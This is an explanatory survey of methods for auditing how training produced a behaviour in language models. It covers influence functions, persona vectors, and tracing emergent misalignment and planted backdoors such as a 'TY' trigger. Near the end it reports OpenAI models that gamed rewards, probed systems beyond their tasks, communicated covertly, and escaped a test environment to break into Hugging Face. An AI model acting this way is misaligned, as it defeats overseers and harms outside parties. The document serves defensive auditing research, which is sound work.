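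The gradient measures how strongly the example pushes on the weights, and the inverse Hessian accounts for how much the loss on the other examples rises when the weights move. If moving the weights in some direction barely raises that loss, a small push in that direction has a large effect.

An auditor usually wants to know about a behaviour rather than the weights. Let $f$ be any number that measures the behaviour and changes smoothly with the weights, such as the probability of a harmful answer. Its predicted change is

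$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified digit and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predictions closely matched the actual changes. They also showed that influence differs from similarity. One training image of a 7 made the classifier less confident that another image was a 7, although comparing their pixels would have suggested that it was helpful.

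The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Language model training doesn't meet this assumption, because the loss has many dips and developers stop training before reaching the bottom of one. The formula can also be inaccurate even when the assumption holds.

### A worked case in which the estimate fails

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and predicts $y = \theta x$. The training data are the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 6), and the loss on each is $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$.

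1. The gradient of the summed loss is $(\theta - 1) + (\theta - 1) + 2(2\theta - 6) = 6\theta - 14$. It is zero at $\theta = 14/6 \approx 2.33$.
2. The Hessian is the sum of the squared $x$ values, $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$.
3. The gradient of the loss on (2, 6) at the fitted weight is $2(2 \times 2.33 - 6) \approx -2.67$.
4. The formula predicts that removing (2, 6) will change $\theta$ by $-2.67 / 6 \approx -0.44$.
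5. Refitting to the two remaining points gives $\theta = 1$, a change of $-1.33$.

The prediction is too small by a factor of three. For either of the other points, the predicted change is much closer, at +0.22 compared with +0.27 from refitting.

The error arises because the formula keeps the Hessian at 6, even though (2, 6) contributes 4 of that. Removing the point reduces the Hessian to 2, a third of its original value, so the weight moves three times as far as the formula predicts. Statisticians call a point's share of the Hessian its leverage, $h$, which here is 4/6.

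*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by computing the Hessian without the example in question. In simple models, this amounts to dividing the old estimate by $1 - h$. In the worked case, this gives $-0.44 / (1 - 2/3) = -1.33$, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on simple classifiers of images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data at a time. The ordinary formula typically underestimated the effect, while the corrected one stayed close to the results of refitting. The gap widened when the model had about as many weights as examples, or more.

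The error is a problem for an auditor looking for sabotage, because a planted example may well be unlike everything else in the data, which gives it high leverage. In one test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabelled photographs, such as a car labelled as a truck, and the ordinary formula understated how much each one had changed the classifier's prediction.

### Scaling up to language models

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang computed only the matrix's products with particular vectors, which avoids storing it but is very slow for a large model. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's Hessian with a combination of two much smaller matrices, one computed from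 the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices have about 34 million entries in total, compared with about 280 trillion in the layer's Hessian.

Other methods drop the Hessian and compare gradients directly. An example gets a high score if training on it pushes the weights in the direction that strengthens the behaviour. A gradient has one number for every weight, so these methods usually multiply it by a random matrix that shortens it to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. Comparing angles is also safer than comparing raw dot products, because short answers tend to produce larger gradients and can rank at the top by dot product merely for being short.

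A third group of methods uses activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To score a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, they compare it with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given before training:

$$\text{score} = v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

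Here $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ the activations. A high score means the training answer expresses more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait. A version called the vector filter uses less compute because it leaves out the model's own answer. It can give high scores to examples that would change the model little, because the model would already have written something similar.

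*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines such vectors with influence functions. It replaces the gradient of an output with the gradient of the activation along $v$ and keeps the Hessian. The paper also shows that the persona-vector score is a rough approximation of this method, obtained by replacing the Hessian and the terms that link weights to activations with identity matrices.

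Concept Influence starts its search from a concept because a search starting from one output often returns examples that merely share its wording. When asked about revenge, a fine-tuned model gave a violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, using an "evil" vector, found material on oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

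Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the full persona-vector score, and nearly 20 minutes with either influence functions or Concept Influence. The times for the last two methods exclude inverting the Hessian.

### Tracing an unplanned fault in OLMo 2

The most realistic test so far examined a fault that nobody planted. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 from before and after preference training. Both checkpoints refused a harmful request posed on its own. When the user added a harmless instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words", the later checkpoint sometimes complied, while the earlier one still refused. Safety tests that pose harmful requests only on their own would miss this fault.

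They traced the fault in five steps:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which only the later checkpoint gave a harmful answer, and only when the prompt included a format instruction.
2. They ran each harmful answer and the earlier checkpoint's harmless answer through the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted the average activations of one from those of the other. The mean of the 150 differences became the vector for the behaviour.
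3. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations of the rejected answer from those of the accepted answer.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely these differences pointed along the behaviour's vector.
5. They removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched the accepted and rejected answers, and repeated preference training from the earlier checkpoint.

Before retraining anything, they checked that the vector captured the right behaviour. Adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 29% when the requests included a format instruction, but had little effect otherwise.

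The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining, measured on 100 answers to each of 120 prompts. Retraining on the unchanged data produced 7.63% harmful answers. LESS is a gradient-comparison method. The toxicity judge is a language model that rates how much more toxic the accepted answer is than the rejected one.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
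|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

The activation vector achieved the largest reductions, about 63% from removing pairs and 78% from switching them. But the toxicity judge did better with a budget of only 3,000 pairs, and it doesn't need access to activations. Rates after random removals ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, which shows how much results can vary by chance. Xiao and Aranguri's error bars cover the choice of prompts but not differences between training runs, so gaps of about a percentage point between methods may mean little.

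Switching 30,000 pairs at random also lowered the rate considerably, so part of the 78% didn't depend on which pairs the vector selected. Switching the selected pairs also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2% and made it refuse more safe requests. Random switching did about the same damage. Removing pairs left the mathematics score intact, so it is the cleaner test of the ranking.

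The top-ranked pairs suggest how the fault arose. In most of them, a user asked for something harmful or explicit, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected answer refused. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the study from Aranguri's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, summarises some of them. In one, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and in another, for a crude comic scene about a real American football player. The OLMo 2 developers had collected the answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the top-scoring answer as the accepted one. GPT-4o probably sometimes rewarded an answer for following detailed instructions when a refusal should have scored higher.

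In one pair at the other end of the ranking, the accepted answer was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Data that counteract the fault can therefore also train the model to refuse harmless requests, which may explain some of the side effects of switching.

The dataset recorded which model had written each answer, so Xiao and Aranguri could also remove whole sources. Dropping every pair from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful answers by up to 85%, more than removing individual pairs by any ranking did. This is a good reason to record the source of each answer.

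It is less clear that attribution would have found the fault. Xiao and Aranguri compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those that showed similar changes. One group contained harmful requests that the later checkpoint had begun to accept, and Xiao and Aranguri credit this procedure with revealing the fault. Goodfire is more cautious and does not claim that the grouping alone would lead someone to the effect of format instructions. A person still has to look at the groups and notice what is wrong.

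### Which bad examples make a model bad in general

In OLMo 2, the responsible data resembled the behaviour. Emergent misalignment is a harder case because the data resembles the behaviour only weakly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear when they presented the same code in a harmless educational context, so the flaws in the code alone could not explain it. Other researchers have since produced the effect with other material, including bad medical advice.

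Kowal and colleagues used four datasets of this kind, each half benign and half flawed. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned the model again and had a language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Removal lowered the ratings substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset was rated near 1 on a 100-point scale, and a model trained on a selected subset was rated about ten times as high.

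The methods that need little compute worked well when the training data were on similar subjects to the test questions, as with bad medical advice and objectionable opinions. They became unreliable on a dataset of incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because auditors would most need help finding causes with no obvious connection to the behaviour.

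On ordinary assistant conversations, however, the vector filter did best. Kowal and colleagues used it to select the safest 5% of a public dataset. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole dataset, and its "evil" rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Before this training, the model scored 0.5, so there was little harm to remove.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit research organisation EleutherAI report the most careful retraining tests of the group. Each of their datasets contained 5,900 training examples, all of them bad advice on cars, careers or education. To measure the behaviour, they sampled the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 test questions and had a second model score them. They then computed a gradient that contrasted the aligned answers with the misaligned ones, so that it wouldn't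 merely reflect what all the answers had in common, such as being in English. For each filter they tried, they repeated the training 12 times with different starting values and data orders.

The table shows the results of removing 20% of the career advice before fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model. WildGuard is an existing classifier that rates how harmful a text is without using information about the model under study.

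| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20% by WildGuard | About 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, but removing some of them made the model worse. The influence scores reflected something that the harmfulness ratings did not, though removing the most influential fifth of the examples improved the model by only about five percentage points.

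The harmfulness ratings worked much better for choosing what to train on. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence or harmfulness score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. With both scores, the higher-scoring groups tended to produce more misaligned models, and the trend was usually steeper for influence. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by 20. In another test, on a mix of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly and EK-FAC did less well, but filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much. An auditor should run a plain harmfulness classifier first, because it is easy to use and sometimes works nearly as well as influence scores, but an example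 with a low harmfulness rating may still have contributed to the behaviour.

Influence also depends on the model. Scores from Qwen and Llama models were generally less effective for filtering OLMo's training data than OLMo's own scores. When Paulo and colleagues computed scores for the same model after different training runs, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. An outside auditor who uses an open model as a stand-in for a closed one could therefore blame the wrong examples.

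Nobody has fully explained what makes an example influential. Paulo and colleagues found that influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, found a related pattern in individual words. They started with a model that someone else had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and scored each token of the training answers by how much the fine-tuning had raised its probability:

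$$s = \log p_{\text{after}}(\text{token}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(\text{token})$$

The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. In the Llama model, few of the top tokens were medical terms, and many were words that express certainty or play down a risk, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

They then fine-tuned smaller models on the same text but ignored the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The models could still read those tokens but were not trained to produce them. Misaligned answers to non-medical questions fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in a small Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% in a small Qwen model. When a random 40% of tokens was ignored instead, the rates were 8.0% for Llama and 6.4% for Qwen.

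These reductions are large, but Masud and Parvez trained each model only once. The high-scoring tokens were also harder to predict on average, so ignoring them removed more of the training signal than ignoring random ones did. Measured by perplexity, the treated Llama model was about half as good as the fully trained one at predicting new examples of the bad advice, so some of the improvement may come from weaker learning in general. Masud and Parvez argue against this, pointing out that the loss of accuracy was mainly on the confident wording and much less on the medical terms. In Qwen, however, the link with confident wording largely disappeared once they allowed for how rare the words were.

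### Finding examples that someone planted

When researchers plant examples in the training data, they know which ones a tracing method should find. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, used planted data to compare a new method, representation gradient tracing, with six older ones. The new method gives each example a signature with two parts. The first is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how those activations would have to change to make that answer more likely. An example gets a high score if its signature resembles that of the unwanted output.

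One test mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones. Another planted a backdoor by adding the trigger "TY" to 5% of 5,000 prompts and changing the sentiment of the answers. A third added 100 false statements, such as that the symbol for silver is Na, to 900 ordinary examples. The table shows what share of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor | False symbol for silver |
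|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 5.6% | 5.3% | 34.7% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.9% |

A random ranking would score about 5% in the first two columns, so ordinary influence functions were close to useless there. The results for LESS need some caution, because a separate efficiency comparison in the same paper lists its score for finding harmful examples with this model as 85.1%.

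The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and colleagues showed that the planted examples as a group caused the behaviours, which appeared in at most 11.4% of tests after fine-tuning on clean data and in at least 77.9% after fine-tuning on the poisoned data. But they did not report retraining the model without the examples their method ranked highest. In the backdoor test, the planted prompts and the test prompts all began with the same trigger, so a method that only recognised similar inputs might have scored well without measuring any effect on training. The planted examples were also plentiful. If only one document in hundreds of thousands were poisoned, as in the pretraining experiments with 250 poisoned documents, a method would need an extremely low false-alarm rate for most of its top 100 to be poisoned.

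### What retraining can establish

Retraining without the suspected examples is the strongest test available, because it directly measures the effect of removing them, which the scores only estimate. If the behaviour weakens more than it does after removing an equal number of random examples, then something in the removed set contributed to it under that training recipe.

This does not show that every removed example contributed. In the OLMo 2 study, removing 3,000 pairs chosen by the toxicity judge had most of the effect of removing 30,000 chosen by the best method, so many of the 30,000 probably did not contribute. The auditor also has to check that the new model hasn't simply learned less. Paulo and colleagues saw some of this when they trained on only the least influential fifth of the bad advice. The model became less misaligned in general, but it also gave bad advice less often in the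 subject it was trained on, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

A more basic difficulty arises when many examples act jointly. Add a second copy of (2, 6) to the worked case, giving (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 6) and (2, 6). The fitted weight is now 2.6. Removing one copy of (2, 6) changes it by only $-0.27$, because the other copy keeps the weight high. Removing both changes it by $-1.6$. The two separate effects add up to $-0.53$, a third of the real total, even though each is exactly right for one removal. Better estimates for single examples cannot solve this. Rubinstein and Hopkins' correction also adds up separate effects, and their accuracy guarantee requires that different examples pull the weights in largely unrelated directions. The limit on the error grows with the square of the number of examples removed.

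Language models show the same redundancy. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on a random 5% of the bad advice, it became at least as misaligned as with all of it. Removing any single example would therefore make almost no difference, even though the examples together caused the misalignment. The same is probably true of poisoned documents. If 250 are enough to plant a backdoor and an attacker has inserted 500, an auditor could delete 200, see little change, and wrongly conclude that those 200 were harmless.

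In principle, Shapley values, a method from game theory, can deal with redundancy by averaging an example's effect over many subsets of the data. But they require so much retraining that Li and colleagues consider them infeasible for even moderately sized models. A more practical approach is to test whole groups of examples, such as everything from one source or everything that shares a suspicious feature. Training without a group shows whether the behaviour depends on it, while training on the group alone shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. If a group is enough on its own but removing it changes little, other data are probably teaching the model the same thing, and the auditor should keep looking for them.

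## When in training did a behaviour appear, and what rewarded it?

Attribution methods search for the responsible examples in a dataset that existed before training. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because the model writes its own examples during training. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this a circular dependency, in which earlier attempts, or rollouts, change the model and the changed model produces the next ones. If an auditor deleted one rollout and repeated the training, the model would write different rollouts from that point on, and the effect of the deletion would be mixed with the effects of everything that followed.

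An auditor can still ask when the behaviour became more common and whether the reward favoured it. Answering these questions doesn't require retraining if the developer has kept the checkpoints and the rollouts with their scores.

### Building a timeline

The procedure is fairly simple:

1. Define the behaviour so that a program or a second model can count it, and check a sample of the counts by hand.
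2. Choose a fixed set of prompts and run them on every saved checkpoint with the same settings. Include some prompts unlike those used in training, to see whether the behaviour has spread.
3. Plot the rate against the training step and find where it rises.
4. Collect the rollouts from that period and the period before it, and sort them by task.
5. On each task, compare the scores of outputs that show the behaviour with the scores of those that don't.
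6. Search any later training data for the behaviour, because developers often reuse a model's outputs.

The rollouts record how the model behaved at each point in training, so an auditor could skip the second step and count the behaviour in them directly. But the mix of tasks may change during training, so a rise in the count could mean only that the model was getting more of the tasks that provoke the behaviour. A fixed set of prompts avoids this problem.

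Two checkpoints can be enough to identify the stage of training responsible for a behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri compared OLMo 2 before and after preference training and showed that its fault with format instructions arose in between. Finer dating depends on which checkpoints the developer saved. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) followed how models learn to choose the right form of a word. In the Pythia models, this ability began to improve before 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. OLMo 3 seemed to follow the same course, but Ai2 had released no checkpoints from around the time the improvement began, so the paper could not date it.

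The number of samples matters too. With 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, a rise from 1% to 1.5% would be hard to tell from chance.

### Comparing rewards on the same task

Suppose a model uses animal metaphors in a tenth of its stories and never in its code, and the scoring programs give stories 0.8 on average and code 0.4. If an auditor pools all the outputs, animal metaphors will appear to make scores much higher, even if they have no effect on any program's scoring. Comparing attempts at the same task removes this error.

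It also comes closer to how the training works. Many reinforcement learning methods make an attempt more likely if it scored above what was expected for that task. Let $p$ be the share of attempts at a task that show the behaviour, $\bar r_1$ their average score, and $\bar r_0$ the average score of the rest. The average over all attempts is $p\,\bar r_1 + (1-p)\,\bar r_0$, so attempts with the behaviour beat it by $(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$. In an idealised update that changes each attempt's probability in proportion to its lead over the average, the share changes by

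$$\Delta p \approx \eta \, p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Real training is messier, partly because one set of weights serves every task, but the formula gives a rough idea of what to expect.

If $p$ is zero, training cannot reinforce the behaviour even if the reward favours it, so an auditor who finds a faulty reward may still have to find out where the behaviour came from.

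A small preference also compounds. If the score gap multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 1.05 in every round of training, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about 49 rounds to reach 10% and only about 45 more to reach 50%. On a chart, the behaviour seems to start rising late, although the reward has favoured it equally from the start. The auditor should therefore examine rewards from well before the visible rise.

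A score gap doesn't prove that the scoring program rewards the behaviour itself. Animal metaphors might be more common in wittier answers, and the program might be rewarding the wit. The model would pick up the metaphors either way, but the fix would differ. Auditors can test this by editing the metaphors out of some answers and scoring them again.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this procedure applied to a comic fault in a commercial model. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the investigation to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming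 at the time.

Use of the words increased more with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which prompted the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

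The playful prompt explained some of this. However, the habit seemed to grow from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying it. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This percentage measures how consistently the reward favoured the words, not how strongly.

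OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so the finding did not explain why goblins also appeared without it. The researchers tracked goblin mentions over training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights in both cases, but a second cause affecting both could also produce similar increases.

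The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI had used some of the model's own outputs as examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate, which is a good reason to check the counts by hand.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality after launch, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. If a developer trains each model partly on the outputs of the last, an audit can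 find the right cause too late to keep the behaviour out of the next model.

The concentration in one personality, the same-task comparison and the curves together make a good case that the reward was a cause. OpenAI did not report repeating the training without the reward, which would be a stronger test. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to detect, because a program can search for the word, whereas no single word identifies an answer that misleads the user.

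### The training runs behind the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI later applied similar methods to a much more serious problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report includes a review of the models' training. OpenAI searched millions of rollouts, including the models' written reasoning, for the kinds of misconduct seen in the incident, and tracked how often it occurred during training.

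| Behaviour | Where OpenAI measured it | Change over training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | Training runs that contributed to the incident | Rose |
| Probing systems outside the bounds of the task | Part of one such run | Rose |
| Unauthorised communication between agents, of any kind | One such run | Roughly flat |
| More serious unintended communication, such as sharing data with other agents | One such run | Rose sharply |

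The last two rows show why an auditor should grade incidents by severity as well as count them. A plot of only the total rate of unauthorised communication would have shown nothing unusual. The cheating figures, by contrast, can make the behaviour look worse than it was, because the category is broad. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts.

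OpenAI believes its rewards reinforced much of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but submitted a copy of the original and received a positive reward. In another, an agent could not carry out an instruction with the tools provided, so it exceeded the bounds of the task to do it and was also rewarded. Probing was particularly common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. If this explanation is right, part of the fix is the routine work of finding training tasks that a model cannot complete honestly.

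The same pattern appeared in the cybersecurity test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An auditor who ran every checkpoint only on solvable tasks might therefore see very little misconduct at any point in training.

OpenAI's explanation for the communication is more tentative. It had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. Training then rewarded some of the improvised cooperation. The report does not describe a run without the cooperation training, which would be the obvious way to test this explanation.

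The evidence about causes is weaker here than in the goblin investigation. OpenAI gives examples of misconduct that earned a reward, but doesn't systematically compare rewards for misconduct with rewards for honest attempts at the same tasks. The rising curves show when the behaviour became more common, but other things also change during a training run. For example, the model becomes more capable, so it may begin to succeed at misconduct it had been attempting all along. Comparing rewards could help to separate these explanations, as could running early and late checkpoints on the same tasks and counting both failed and successful attempts at misconduct.

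The measurements also depend on the models' reasoning text. In a separate case, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded this text during reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this, estimating that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have added about deploying the models. An auditor should check whether the reasoning text affected any reward before relying on a timeline based on that text.

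OpenAI wrote both the goblin post and the incident report. Both blame the company's own rewards, which makes them somewhat more credible. But outsiders have neither the rollouts nor the scores, so they cannot repeat the analysis or see what it left out. OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations to study the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The training runs fell outside that period.

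OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening during a training run, with the response depending on the severity of the behaviour. A timeline kept for this purpose would also give a later auditor measurements made during training, before anyone knew which behaviour would matter.

### What researchers learn from open checkpoints

Few models have public checkpoints for outsiders to study. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that families of models trained on identical data and released with public checkpoints barely exist for languages other than English. Its researchers had to train five Chinese models of their own, ranging from 14 million to 1.4 billion weights.

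Much of the research on open checkpoints belongs to a field called developmental interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's aim as understanding training as a sequence of phase transitions, meaning fairly abrupt changes from one kind of solution to another. Auditors might be able to detect such changes without testing for any particular behaviour, whereas a timeline of one behaviour is useful only to someone who already suspects it.

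The field's main instrument is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of a network's complexity. Imagine moving a trained model's weights slightly. Some movements make its predictions worse, while others cancel out and change nothing. The coefficient roughly measures how many independent directions of movement make a difference. More precisely, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving aside a slowly changing factor,

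$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Take a model with two weights, which have moved by $u$ and $v$. If the loss rises by $u^2 + v^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If only the sum of the weights matters and the loss rises by $(u+v)^2$, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. The second model is simpler in this sense, because the data fix only one combination of its weights.

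Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large model. Lau and colleagues' method samples weights near a checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and estimates $\lambda$ from how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off, and found that most stages coincided with other changes in the model. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. Over the next two stages it built the induction circuit, which lets it recognise a sequence from earlier in the same text and continue it. Training runs with different random starts gave similar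 stages.

It is less clear that the method works on larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested it on all 154 public checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion weights. The paper used interventions, such as removing a component's output, to find which of the model's 144 components it used to close nested brackets in the right order. With the usual settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size, so it no longer sampled models close to the trained one. Settings tight enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the sampler's built-in assumptions.

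Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to weight settings that preserved the model's predictions, and also measured curvature, or how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. Between consecutive checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its importance to the task, with a median of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so curvature may be better for finding when a change happened than where. Some of their other measures were more specific to individual components. Bracket matching is also an ordinary skill, and they chose it because they knew what a correct solution looks like. An auditor looking at an unexplained bend in a curve would not have that knowledge and would still have to find out what had changed.

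### When an example had its effect

Training data attribution also has to account for timing, because the same example can affect a model differently at different points in training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) demonstrated this with a tiny network that learns the features of plants and animals. Early on, as the network learns to distinguish animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow". Later, as it learns to distinguish mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow".

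Their measure of influence samples weight settings near a checkpoint and asks whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. The theory behind it predicts a peak while the model is moving from one solution to another. Suppose an idealised learner gives a probability $\pi$ to the old solution and $1-\pi$ to the new one. Part of the influence between examples $i$ and $j$ is then proportional to

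$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_i^{\text{old}} - \mu_i^{\text{new}})(\mu_j^{\text{old}} - \mu_j^{\text{new}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average loss on that example under that solution. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the learner is evenly split and less than 0.05 when it is 95% committed. The peak is highest for examples on which the two solutions disagree most, so it could point an auditor to the data that characterise the change.

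Lee and colleagues tested the timing by retraining the small network with examples removed only for short periods. This did the most damage when it coincided with the predicted peak. In a small language model, they gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns, which sped up the formation of the induction circuit much more when the circuit was beginning to form than it did earlier. In the public Pythia models, the influence of repeated patterns on one another grew from about step 128 until about step 30,000, then declined.

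An attribution score calculated only at the end of training could therefore miss an example that mattered at step 10,000. Adding up the scores from every checkpoint doesn't fully solve this, because an early positive effect and a later negative one can cancel out. If an auditor knows when the behaviour formed, counterfactual retraining could also take less compute, because the developer could restart from a checkpoint just before that point, leave out the suspected data for a short period, and see whether the behaviour still appears. However, the theory describes an idealised learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to how developers train networks in practice is an open question.

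Hu and colleagues found a similar progression in reinforcement learning. To avoid the circular dependency, they treated each round of training separately, since the rollouts are fixed once a round's updates begin. In one test, a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. In the early rounds, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic situation. Later, they were mainly those in which the car was close behind another. By the end, the influence scores were near zero and mostly noise, so an auditor who looked only at the last rounds would have found no clear cause for the behaviour, which was well established by then.

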